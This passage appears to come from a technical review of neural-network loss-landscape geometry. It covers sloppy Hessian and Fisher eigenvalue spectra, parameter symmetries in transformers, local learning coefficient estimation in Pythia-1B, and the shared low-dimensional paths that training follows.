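Bauer and colleagues found the same number of stiff directions in ResNet20. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, until it classified every training image correctly. The spectrum had about ten large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones with no obvious lower limit. In the tail, the density of eigenvalues was close to 1/λ, so each factor of ten in λ contained about the same number of them. Classic sloppy models have the same even spread on a logarithmic scale, but here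 it extended across thousands of dimensions.

The untrained network did not have this tail. During training, the number of moderate eigenvalues fell and the number of very small ones rose. Bauer and colleagues then shuffled the labels at random, so that the network had to memorise an arbitrary class for each image. It still reached perfect accuracy, but moderate and large eigenvalues became more common and the smallest became rarer. The architecture and the number of parameters were the same in both cases, so the sloppy tail depends on what the network has to learn.

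Bauer and colleagues also worked out how much such a tail lets parameters vary. If the parameters vary randomly around the optimum, as widely as a fixed average loss allows, each direction contributes an equal share of the loss, so the parameters vary most along the sloppiest directions. If the tail has no lower limit, they can vary enormously, provided that the quadratic approximation still holds that far from the optimum.

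### The spectrum of a language model

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) reported in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a power law, falling as a fixed power of their rank. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) extended this result to language models in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*. They reported that the power law could predict during training how well a language model would do on new data, whereas standard measures of curvature that often work for image networks were nearly useless.

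The most detailed spectrum comes from Meterez and colleagues. They trained a transformer, the standard type of language model, on three billion tokens of web text with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. In runs that used 1 or 64 sequences per training step, the spectrum split into a head and a tail at about rank 8,192. The number of stiff directions therefore matched the vocabulary size, as it matched the number of classes in ResNet20. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The tail's eigenvectors were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each type.

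The eigenvalue of rank i in the tail of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for this loss, fell roughly as i^(−0.96), a result that differs from that of Bauer and colleagues. This exponent corresponds to an eigenvalue density close to 1/λ², so each tenfold range of λ contains about eleven times as many eigenvalues as the range above it. The eigenvalues therefore fall much more slowly than in classic sloppy models, where they shrink by a constant factor from one to the next.

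Whether the sloppy directions can be ignored depends on how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. At a minimum of the loss, a small random change to all the parameters raises the expected loss in proportion to the sum of the eigenvalues. If each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a constant factor, the first few make up nearly all of that sum. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.96, the very weak directions together are not negligible, because the eigenvalues ranked between one million and ten million add up to about ten per cent more than those ranked between 100,000 and one million.

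The Hessian's tail fell even more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.65. The two matrices differ by the term R, which contains the prediction errors, so R seems to matter in the tail even though the largest eigenvalues of the raw matrices agree. The estimates for the Hessian are less certain because Lanczos quadrature has to resolve both large negative and large positive eigenvalues before it reaches the tail.

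Meterez and colleagues also tested how far the quadratic approximation holds. They saved the model at intervals, then continued training from each saved version with the true loss replaced by its quadratic approximation. Starting 90 per cent of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth for at least another 8.4 per cent of the training budget. Starting at the halfway point, it stayed that accurate for at most 1.9 per cent. The step size gradually decreased in these runs, and agreement was very poor when it stayed constant. The spectrum of a finished model can therefore describe changes that are larger than infinitesimal, at least along the path that training takes.

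Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, found a similar law for activations, the values inside the network as it processes an input. Here the Fisher matrix measures how changing those values alters the next-token probabilities. Its eigenvalues fell roughly as one over their rank between ranks 2 and 80, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Picozzi predicted them by multiplying each token's probability by the squared distance of its row in the unembedding matrix from the average row, then sorting the results. Between ranks 8 and 32, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23. This shows one way a power law can arise, but it does not explain the parameter spectrum at ranks in the millions.

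K-FAC and many other approximations simplify the Hessian by treating each layer separately. Granziol and Juarev tested this on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters by comparing the full product Hv with the product for each of its 28 layers alone. The relative error was 0.94, and the cosine between the two vectors averaged 0.31. Yet *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) cites reports that the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal in GPT-2 and another small language model, with most of the curvature inside separate blocks of parameters. The two findings may be compatible. If every pair of layers interacted as strongly as a layer does with itself, the cosine would be about 0.19. A value of 0.31 suggests that a layer's own block is larger than a typical block linking it to another layer, but smaller than the 27 others combined.

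The second model, DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, gave a relative error of 1.21 and an average cosine of almost zero. Exact products are unlikely to give this result, because the full product is a sum that includes the single-layer product, so the two should be partly aligned for a random vector. Numerical error may explain some of the result.

### Why most single-weight sensitivities are small

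The diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix measure the effect of changing one weight at a time. Estimating them takes little enough computation that it can be done for every weight in a language model. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, did this for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, using the model's own answers to mathematics problems. The group averages they report imply that the 0.05 per cent of weights with the largest entries account for about 80 per cent of the total, and the top 5 per cent account for about 92 per cent.

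To explain the small entries, Zhang and colleagues start from the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a weight matters only if it moves the logits of different tokens by different amounts. If z_a is the logit of token a, the contribution of one position in the text to the Fisher entry of weight θᵢ is

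fᵢ = Var(∂z_a/∂θᵢ),

where the variance is over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. When the model generates the text itself, the expected contributions of successive positions simply add up.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that many weights have a similar effect on all the tokens to which the model gives high probability, and so hardly change the balance between them. After the words "She drank a cup of", for example, a weight that favours liquids in general would raise "tea" and "coffee" together. To test this, they recomputed the variance with all tokens in the vocabulary equally likely. The average entry was 22 × 10⁻⁶ with the model's own probabilities and 141 × 10⁻⁶ with equal ones, a ratio of 0.16. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which trains the model on rewards for its own answers, the ratio was 0.04.

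This test does not isolate the proposed cause, because the ratio could also have fallen if training made the model more confident, which reduces the variance. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a weight moves their logits apart by one unit. The variance is 0.25 if the tokens are equally likely but only about 0.01 if one of them has a probability of 99 per cent. A model that is confident about the next token will therefore have small Fisher entries even if its weights shift the candidates' logits by very different amounts.

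A small Fisher entry Fᵢ limits how large a weight's expected gradient can be. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected gradient is at most √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the training objective. Before reinforcement learning began, the 1 per cent of weights with the largest Fisher entries included 47 per cent of the weights with the largest gradients.

But changing many weights together can have a large effect even when their diagonal entries are small. If a million weights have equal entries and each moves by the same amount, their joint effect can be up to a million times the sum of their separate effects. We can't rule this out from the diagonal alone.

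### The dependence on units

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a well-known objection to the idea that networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima, where the curvature is low. Their objection rests on the fact that eigenvalues change with the units of the parameters. Many networks use rectified units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As in the two-weight network, one can multiply all the weights into a layer by a positive number α and divide all the weights out of it by α without changing the network's output. This divides the Hessian block for the incoming weights by α² and multiplies the block for the outgoing weights by α². Dinh and colleagues prove that, at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, some choice of α makes the largest eigenvalue as large as one likes.

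The objection also applies to rankings of stiff and sloppy directions, because a suitable change of coordinates can make every positive eigenvalue at a minimum equal to 1, and the ranking then disappears. However, smooth, invertible changes of coordinates never alter how many eigenvalues are positive and how many are zero at a minimum. They also leave the effect of a specific edit unchanged, because the KL divergence between two given networks depends only on their outputs. Calling one direction stiffer than another therefore requires a way to compare step lengths, while saying that an edit hardly changes the outputs does not.

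Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, recommend making that choice explicit by specifying a metric, a matrix M that defines the length of a step. At a minimum of the loss, the eigenvalues of M⁻¹H are the same in all coordinates if one converts M along with the Hessian H. Using the ordinary eigenvalues of H implicitly sets M to the identity matrix, and the inconsistency arises when people change coordinates but keep the identity.

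Another option is to measure relative changes in each weight, as Gutenkunst and colleagues did for models in systems biology. A third is to remove the symmetries first by treating all weight settings related by a symmetry as one point. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) and *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) both argue for defining curvature on this reduced space. For the two-weight network, a simple version of this is to rescale the weights until they are equal. The table gives the nonzero eigenvalue under each convention, in units of E[x²].

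| How step lengths are compared | Weights (3, 1) | Weights (30, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 10 | about 900 |
| Metric converted from (3, 1) | 10 | 10 |
| Relative changes | 18 | 18 |
| Weights first made equal | 6 | 6 |

Each of the last three conventions gives the two equivalent networks the same value, but that value differs between conventions. They replace an accidental choice of units with a deliberate one that still has to be justified. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Fisher matrix, although it measures changes in behaviour, has zero eigenvalues in networks with more parameters than they need, so it cannot serve as a proper metric. It also would not help to rank directions. When the fit is perfect, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix, so every direction that is not free would get the same eigenvalue, 1.

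One can also check whether a finding holds under a reasonable change of units. Adam, the training algorithm that Meterez and colleagues used, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, in effect giving each parameter its own unit. They computed spectra with and without this rescaling. Between ranks 100,000 and ten million, the Gauss–Newton tail had the same shape in both, apart from a constant factor. The head was less robust. In the run with 1,024 sequences per step, it was no longer concentrated in the unembedding, which they attribute to Adam's rescaling. The exponent of the tail is therefore better supported than the number of stiff directions, although a less natural choice of units could still change the exponent.

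### What an average over inputs hides

All these matrices are averages over inputs. Suppose a direction affects a language model only when a certain token appears, which happens once in a million positions. Averaging divides the direction's curvature by a million, so it will lie far down the tail even if a small step along it ruins every sentence that contains the token.

Meterez and colleagues found such cases when they trained the quadratic approximation with Adam's scaling factors held fixed. Each token has its own row of weights in the embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and a row gets no gradient from text without its token. Adam's record of the row's recent gradients therefore shrinks towards zero. When the token appears, Adam divides by this tiny number and takes a huge step. Nearly every run diverged after a single spike until they removed the most extreme 1 per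 cent of sequences. They saw the same problem with rarely active units inside the network.

Averaging over inputs can dilute a rare effect in the Fisher matrix but cannot cancel it, because each input's contribution is zero or positive along any direction. A zero eigenvalue therefore rules out a first-order effect on any input in the sample. In the Hessian, positive curvature on some inputs can cancel negative curvature on others, so a direction can look flat on average while it raises the loss on half the data and lowers it on the other half.

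To find out whether a sloppy direction matters for rare inputs, researchers have to test those inputs separately and look at the largest changes as well as the mean. Using more data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Granziol and Juarev used thirty times as much text for Pythia-160M and saw no meaningful change in the spectrum, and Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens. These checks show only that the average is accurate.

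## Which directions are exactly free, and what does curvature miss?

A tiny eigenvalue in a measured spectrum may belong to a direction that matters slightly, one that matters only for larger steps, or one along which the network's function never changes. Sampling and rounding errors blur the smallest eigenvalues, so the spectrum alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. To show that a direction is exactly free, we have to work from the network's formula. The result holds for every possible input.

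### Symmetries of the architecture

Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of n units has n! equivalent settings. These settings are usually separate points, and moving along the straight line between two of them changes the function. For example, the network f(x) = relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x), where relu replaces negative values with zero, computes |x| with weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x.

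Multiplying a rectified unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive α and dividing its outgoing weights by α, as Dinh and colleagues did, leaves the network's output unchanged, because relu(αz) = α relu(z). Each unit can have its own α, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 free dimensions. The identity fails for smooth units such as GELU, which many language models use.

Transformers have a larger freedom in attention, the step that moves information between positions in a text. Each layer has several attention heads. A head decides how strongly position i should draw on position j from the score

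s = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Only the product of the two matrices affects the score. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. If M is a rotation, this amounts to rotating the queries and keys together. Some models, including the Pythia family, encode position by rotating queries and keys themselves, and M must then be compatible with those rotations.

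The matrices that determine what a head copies, W_V and W_O, have the same freedom without that restriction. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the matrix corresponding to M is 256 by 256, which gives 65,536 free dimensions, or about 3 per cent of the head's 2.1 million parameters.

The unembedding has a simpler symmetry. Adding the same vector to every token's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

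### The direction that LayerNorm makes inert

Transformers regularly rescale their internal vectors to keep them at a manageable size. One common method, LayerNorm, takes a vector of d values, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If we call the results zᵢ, the output is

yᵢ = γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ,

where γᵢ and βᵢ are learned parameters. The zᵢ always add up to zero because their mean has been removed. If no γᵢ is zero, we can substitute zᵢ = (yᵢ − βᵢ)/γᵢ to get

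Σ yᵢ/γᵢ = Σ βᵢ/γᵢ.

The right-hand side does not depend on the input, so LayerNorm's output never varies along the direction (1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d).

This produces a free direction in the parameters of the next layer. Suppose a unit there computes Σ wᵢyᵢ + b. Adding c/γᵢ to every wᵢ raises the result by c Σ βᵢ/γᵢ, which is the same for all inputs, so it has the same effect as changing the bias. Subtracting that amount from b cancels it exactly.

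RMSNorm, a newer alternative to LayerNorm, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, prove that without this subtraction, γ alone does not determine any inert direction. For example, if the inputs are independent Gaussian values, the outputs vary in every direction.

They tested both results on 14 pretrained language and vision models with up to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the predicted direction with the direction along which the final normalisation's output varied least. The cosine between the two was 1.000 to three decimal places in the nine LayerNorm models and at most 0.10 in the five RMSNorm models. The LayerNorm result was guaranteed, so the test mainly confirms that the measurements were accurate. The measured direction matched the prediction even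 in the most demanding case, an image classifier called ViT-B/16, whose γ values vary so much that the predicted direction is almost perpendicular to the direction with equal entries.

Shirodkar and Narayanan also report that training opens other directions about a thousand times "deeper" than this one. That comparison is misleading because they used average squared activations, which include the constant offset from β as well as the variation between inputs. In one block of the smallest Pythia model, the average was 2.40 along the predicted direction and 0.00196 along the smallest one. The variance along the predicted direction is exactly zero, so the whole 2.40 comes from the offset, and activations cannot vary less along any other direction.

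Together, these symmetries cover only a few per cent of the dimensions of a model like Pythia-1B. They cannot explain the long sloppy tails measured in practice, where most eigenvalues are small but not zero.

### Volume in place of curvature

Curvature is zero along an exactly free direction, but it is also zero where the loss rises as the fourth power of the step. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, distinguishes these cases by measuring volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks,

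V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number, usually 1 in simple cases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient, or LLC. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost equally well.

Three losses with two parameters, a and b, show how this differs from curvature. Each has its minimum at the origin, and we restrict both parameters to between −1 and 1, which gives a square of area 4.

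For a² + b², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. For a² + b⁴, a can still vary by about √ε, but b can vary by ε^(1/4), so the area is proportional to ε^(3/4). For a²b², the loss is below ε when |ab| < √ε. This region is a cross that follows both axes to the edge of the square, with area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The logarithm appears because two free lines meet at the origin, which makes m equal to 2.

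| Loss | Nonzero eigenvalues at the origin | λ | Area for ε = 10⁻² | Area for ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area for ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 2 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 |
| a² + b⁴ | 1 | 3/4 | 0.11 | 0.0035 | 0.00011 |
| a²b² | 0 | 1/2 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.032 |

A direction with positive curvature adds ½ to λ, a direction along which the loss rises as a fourth power adds ¼, and a free direction adds nothing. If all d parameters have positive curvature, λ is d/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters. Estimating λ as half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues would give 1, ½ and 0 for the three losses, and only the first is correct. At the origin of a²b², every second derivative is zero and changing either parameter alone leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both together raises it.

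A fourth-power rise in the loss along a straight line does not always add ¼ to the volume exponent. In the two-weight network abx, the loss rose this way because the line left a curved path along which the loss is constant. The volume around that path scales as ε^½, as expected from the single nonzero eigenvalue.

Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in bits. Halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying a setting that meets the new tolerance takes λ more bits. They prove that λ, unlike the eigenvalues, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

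This invariance holds only in the limit as ε goes to zero, and in practice nobody needs the loss to match to within a trillionth. For a² + 10⁻¹²b², λ is 1 because both directions have positive curvature. But at any tolerance between 10⁻¹² and 1, b can vary almost freely across the square, so the area scales as √ε, as if λ were ½. With a long tail of small eigenvalues, the effective number of parameters therefore depends on the tolerance.

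### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw random parameter settings w near the trained setting w\*, favouring those with low loss. The probability of drawing w is proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w\*‖²),

where Lₙ is the average loss on n examples and β = 1/log n. The last term keeps the draws close to w\*, and γ sets how strongly. The estimate is

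λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*)),

the average rise in loss over the draws, multiplied by nβ.

We can see why this works by considering one direction at a time and leaving out γ. If the loss rises as ½μu² along a direction, the draws have variance 1/(nβμ), so the average rise is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½, whatever the curvature μ. A stiff direction has a steeper loss, but the draws stay closer to the centre in exact compensation. If the loss rises as u⁴, the same calculation gives ¼. With γ included, a direction of curvature μ contributes

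½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ),

which is close to ½ only when nβμ is much larger than γ. The estimate therefore depends on γ and, through the distance ‖w − w\*‖, on the units of the parameters. It loses the invariance of λ itself.

Researchers usually produce the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with random noise added to every step. Lau and colleagues tested the estimates on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers and for which the true λ is known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also found that in the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower estimates and better test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen almost to zero.

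### Single heads and chosen data

The LLC of a whole network does not show which parts are tightly constrained. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines two refinements. One freezes all weights outside a chosen part, such as one attention head, and measures the volume over the weights in that part. The other measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Both can be applied at once.

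The researchers tracked the estimates for every head in a small two-layer transformer through training. The estimates were similar at first and then separated. Heads of the same type followed similar curves, and clustering the curves recovered types that they had assigned from the heads' behaviour. Heads with simple rules ended with low values, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high values.

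Two induction heads had nearly the same refined measure on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues removed each head and found that the predictions that suffered most from losing the head with the higher value involved more punctuation and special characters, so the refined measure had correctly predicted a difference between the two. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, called susceptibilities, to measure how a head's average rise in loss responds to a small change in the data.

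A low value for each part separately does not guarantee that the parts are free together. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example f(a, b) = a + b − ab at a = b = 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. With u = 1 − a and v = 1 − b, the squared error near this point is u²v², which has the same form as the a²b² loss. Each parameter is a backup for the other, so measuring them one at a time finds no constraint.

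Researchers had already taken an interest in free directions as an aid to interpretability, the effort to work out how networks compute their answers. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Bushnaq and colleagues, argued that parameters with no role in a computation obscure its structure, and looked for descriptions of networks that leave out this freedom. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which grew out of the same line of research, uses a method that searches for directions that are free on some inputs but not others, and no one has to choose the groups of inputs beforehand.

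### A test on a billion-parameter language model

In 2026, Ji and colleagues were the first to compare these measurements with an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model. They used Pythia-1B, which has 154 public training checkpoints. Each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of hidden units that processes each position separately), for a total of 144 components.

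The task was to close nested brackets of up to four types. The final model ranked the correct closing bracket first 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. The researchers first removed components and observed the effect, and in this way identified 26 that carry out the task without using geometry to find them.

They then shifted the weights of each component along random directions, in proportion to the typical size of its weights. The loss was the KL divergence from the unmodified model's predictions at the positions of closing brackets. This makes the trained setting an exact minimum, which ordinary loss does not guarantee. For steps of relative size r, the average loss is

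A r² + B r⁴ + smaller terms.

A is half the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the component's Fisher matrix, and B measures the first departure from a parabola. Each shift counted as preserving the predictions if the divergence was at most 0.02 and accuracy changed by at most two percentage points.

For small random changes, curvature accounted for nearly all of the effect, so the quartic term adds little. In a panel of 33 components, the average loss typically differed from the Fisher approximation by 0.04 per cent at r = 0.025, 0.65 per cent at r = 0.1 and 2.5 per cent at r = 0.2. The difference reached about 10 per cent at r = 0.4, but at that size most components had some shifts that no longer preserved the predictions. An average over random directions could still hide a few directions with no curvature and a strong fourth-power rise in the loss.

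Ji and colleagues also estimated each component's Fisher spectrum, which let them calculate the quadratic part of the LLC estimate for any sampling settings. In theory, the estimate should level off at λ as the weight on the loss increases, but each tenfold increase multiplied the estimate by about four over the main range they studied, and by more beyond it. The spectrum has no gap, so each increase added weaker directions to the count. For these components, the estimate is a count of directions above a chosen threshold and does not converge to a single effective number of parameters.

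The comparison with mechanism gave mixed results. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate and the effect of removing a component ranked the components fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the mechanism. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when the researchers measured shifts in absolute terms, which also changed the size of the shifts.

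Over training, changes in A correlated with changes in the effect of removing a component (median 0.51, after controlling for overall loss, weight size and training step). But pairing each component's A with the typical removal effect across the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Most of the association therefore reflects a trend that all components share.

The count of constrained directions was more specific, correlating at 0.40 with the component's own removal effect and at 0.13 with the typical one. It performed worst, at 0.09, for the 26 components that carry out the task, where it would have been most useful. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components grow in importance by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which increases the curvature but not the count.

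The eight first-layer heads showed the backup problem in practice. Removing all of them together did far more damage than the total from removing each one alone, yet their joint LLC estimate was 5.8 per cent below the sum of their separate estimates. A low joint estimate therefore does not mean that a group is safe to remove.

These results come from one model and one artificial task. They show that curvature and volume-based counts carry some information about what a component does, but neither can yet replace removing the component and observing what happens.

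### How far the sampler should go

The sampler must move far enough to explore the region around the trained setting, but not so far that it enters a different region. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes choosing γ to balance these two requirements. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler on a single trained model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimated LLC.

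Ji and colleagues ran 48 chains of SGLD, the usual sampler, on five components of Pythia-1B and the full model, with settings scaled up from a calibration on a single head. No chain finished in the region where predictions were preserved, and the weights typically ended up displaced by almost five times their own size. The full model's loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens.

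The default settings of the standard software did no better, giving negative estimates in at least 21 of 24 cases, although a true LLC cannot be negative. The chains had partly trained the model on the test examples, so the average loss fell below its starting value. Holding the weights in place required a γ so large that the loss had almost no influence on the draws. They therefore checked every shift directly instead of relying on γ.

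These failures do not invalidate results from small models, where the estimates have matched known values or independently identified head types. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. But at large scale, a change in an estimate may reflect how the loss behaves far from the trained model.

One remedy is to calibrate the sampler on deep linear networks, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does. *From Global to Local* (2025) benchmarks samplers on such networks, with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and finds that samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter perform best. Settings that work on a linear network may still fail on a transformer, whose symmetries and spectrum are different. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November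 2026) still chose its settings by trying many values and inspecting the runs, and left the robustness of this procedure to future work.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume directly instead of using SGLD. Its method can use KL divergence as the cost function, so it doesn't need a minimum of the loss or an added term to keep the draws nearby. A few samples are enough for a reasonable estimate.

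### Does training prefer a low LLC?

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which does not select a single setting of the parameters. It assigns every setting a probability, called the posterior, based on how well the setting predicts the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, review how the posterior divides between two solutions A and B. For n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is approximately

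n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower LLC (λ) is more probable. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 5 in λ gives odds of 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, to one in its favour. With a million examples, a loss that is lower by only 0.0014 per example offsets a λ that is higher by 100.

Training follows gradients to one setting rather than sampling from the posterior. Wang and Murfet state that the correspondence between the two is a hypothesis, not a theorem. They tested a consequence of it on small transformers that classify bracket sequences. A model can fit the training data perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest correctly or by checking only that there are equally many of each kind. When they changed the training data to raise the LLC of one rule, the proportion of trained models that learned the other rule shifted. The hypothesis predicts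 this shift, but changing the data also alters every gradient during training, which could shift the proportion for other reasons.

The ResNet18 results point to a limit of the hypothesis. The learning rate and batch size both affected the LLC of the solution that training found, but the posterior depends on the architecture, the data and the prior, not on either of these settings. The posterior alone therefore cannot predict which solution a given training run will reach. The LLC still describes the surroundings of whichever network training produces, because its definition does not depend on how training reached it.

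## Why do different networks depend on the same few directions?

Training can end at very different weights, depending on the learning rate, batch size and random starting point, but the resulting networks' predictions vary much less. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs in 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, training algorithm, learning rate, batch size and initial weights, among other things. The six architectures had between 0.3 million and 43.9 million parameters and included a vision transformer and several convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The researchers saved each network about 70 times during training, producing 151,407 models.

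The researchers compared the models by the probabilities each one gave to the ten classes on all 50,000 training images. Ten probabilities that add up to one leave nine free numbers per image, so each model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. This space is the same for every architecture, and training traces a path through it. The paths start near a point they call "ignorance", where every class has a probability of 0.1, and move towards the "truth", where the correct class always has a probability of 1.

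The paths lie close to a single surface with few dimensions. Three dimensions capture 76 per cent of the structure in the distances between models, and fifty capture 98 per cent. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that two dimensions capture 71 per cent and that the networks have 0.6 to 50 million weights. Predictions on the 10,000 test images are slightly more spread out, with three dimensions capturing 63 per cent and fifty capturing 95 per cent. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, three dimensions captured 84 per cent.

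### How the embedding works

These percentages come from intensive principal component analysis (inPCA), a method for drawing a map from a table of distances. The distance between models u and v is

B(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pᵤ(c|xₙ) p_v(c|xₙ)),

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. This is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when the predictions are identical. For a small parameter change d it is about ⅛ dᵀF d, a quarter of the KL divergence, so it agrees with the Fisher matrix nearby and also works for models that are far apart.

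With m models, the distances form an m-by-m matrix D. The method computes

W = −½ L D L,

where multiplying by L on both sides removes the average of every row and column. The eigenvectors of W supply the coordinates. A model's position along axis k is its entry in eigenvector k, multiplied by √|Λₖ|, where Λₖ is the eigenvalue. If one keeps all the axes, the squared separations on the map equal the original distances exactly.

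Some of the eigenvalues are negative, which cannot happen in ordinary principal component analysis. An example with three models shows why. They answer a single yes-or-no question and give "yes" probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. B is 1.61 between the outer two and 0.26 between the middle one and either of the others. The map treats B as a squared distance, so the distances are 1.27, 0.51 and 0.51. No ordinary map can show these distances, because the direct distance between the outer points is greater than the distance through the middle point. inPCA can show them because it subtracts squared differences along some axes instead of adding them. The second most important axis of the CIFAR-10 map is one of these.

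The share captured by the first q axes, which Mao and colleagues call explained stress, is

1 − √(Σ_{k>q} Λₖ² / Σₖ Λₖ²).

Squaring the eigenvalues gives little weight to small ones, even when there are many. For example, with one eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand of 0.01, the first dimension would account for 70 per cent of the stress but only 9 per cent of the ordinary variance. The figures therefore show that a few dimensions dominate the distances, but models could still differ in many small ways.

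### What the paths have in common

Some of the agreement is unavoidable. Networks start near ignorance because of how programmers choose the initial weights, and any network that fits the training images perfectly must end near the truth. More surprisingly, they take a similar route in between, and it is not the shortest one. Mao and colleagues could draw a map almost as good as the original from only four points: ignorance, the truth, and two averages of models early and late in training. They suggest that networks of all kinds learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

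Architecture affected the route most, followed by the training algorithm. The larger of two residual networks followed nearly the same path as the smaller one but got further with the same number of updates. The researchers started some networks far from ignorance by first fitting them to random labels, but these networks soon joined the others. Some models did not stay close to the surface, and many of those that were away from it late in training had been trained with Adam.

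Different architectures followed more distinct paths on the test images, where nothing forces the networks' predictions to match. Networks of the same architecture still tended to make the same mistakes.

### What linear models explain

The later paper finds that linear models, which have no hidden layers, trace a similar surface when trained on the same images. A map made from linear models alone also captures much of the deep networks' structure, though it fits them less well. This matters because we can solve linear models exactly.

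A linear model predicts w·x for an input x. On n training examples, its residuals r are its predictions minus the targets. If the rows of the matrix X are the inputs, a step of gradient descent with learning rate α changes the weights by −(α/n)Xᵀr. Multiplying by X gives the change in the predictions, so

r(t + 1) = (I − αK) r(t), with K = XXᵀ/n.

Each eigenvector of K is a mode, and the error in each mode evolves independently of the others. Each training step multiplies the error in a mode with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ. Training therefore removes error fastest in the modes with large eigenvalues, which correspond to the ways the inputs vary most.

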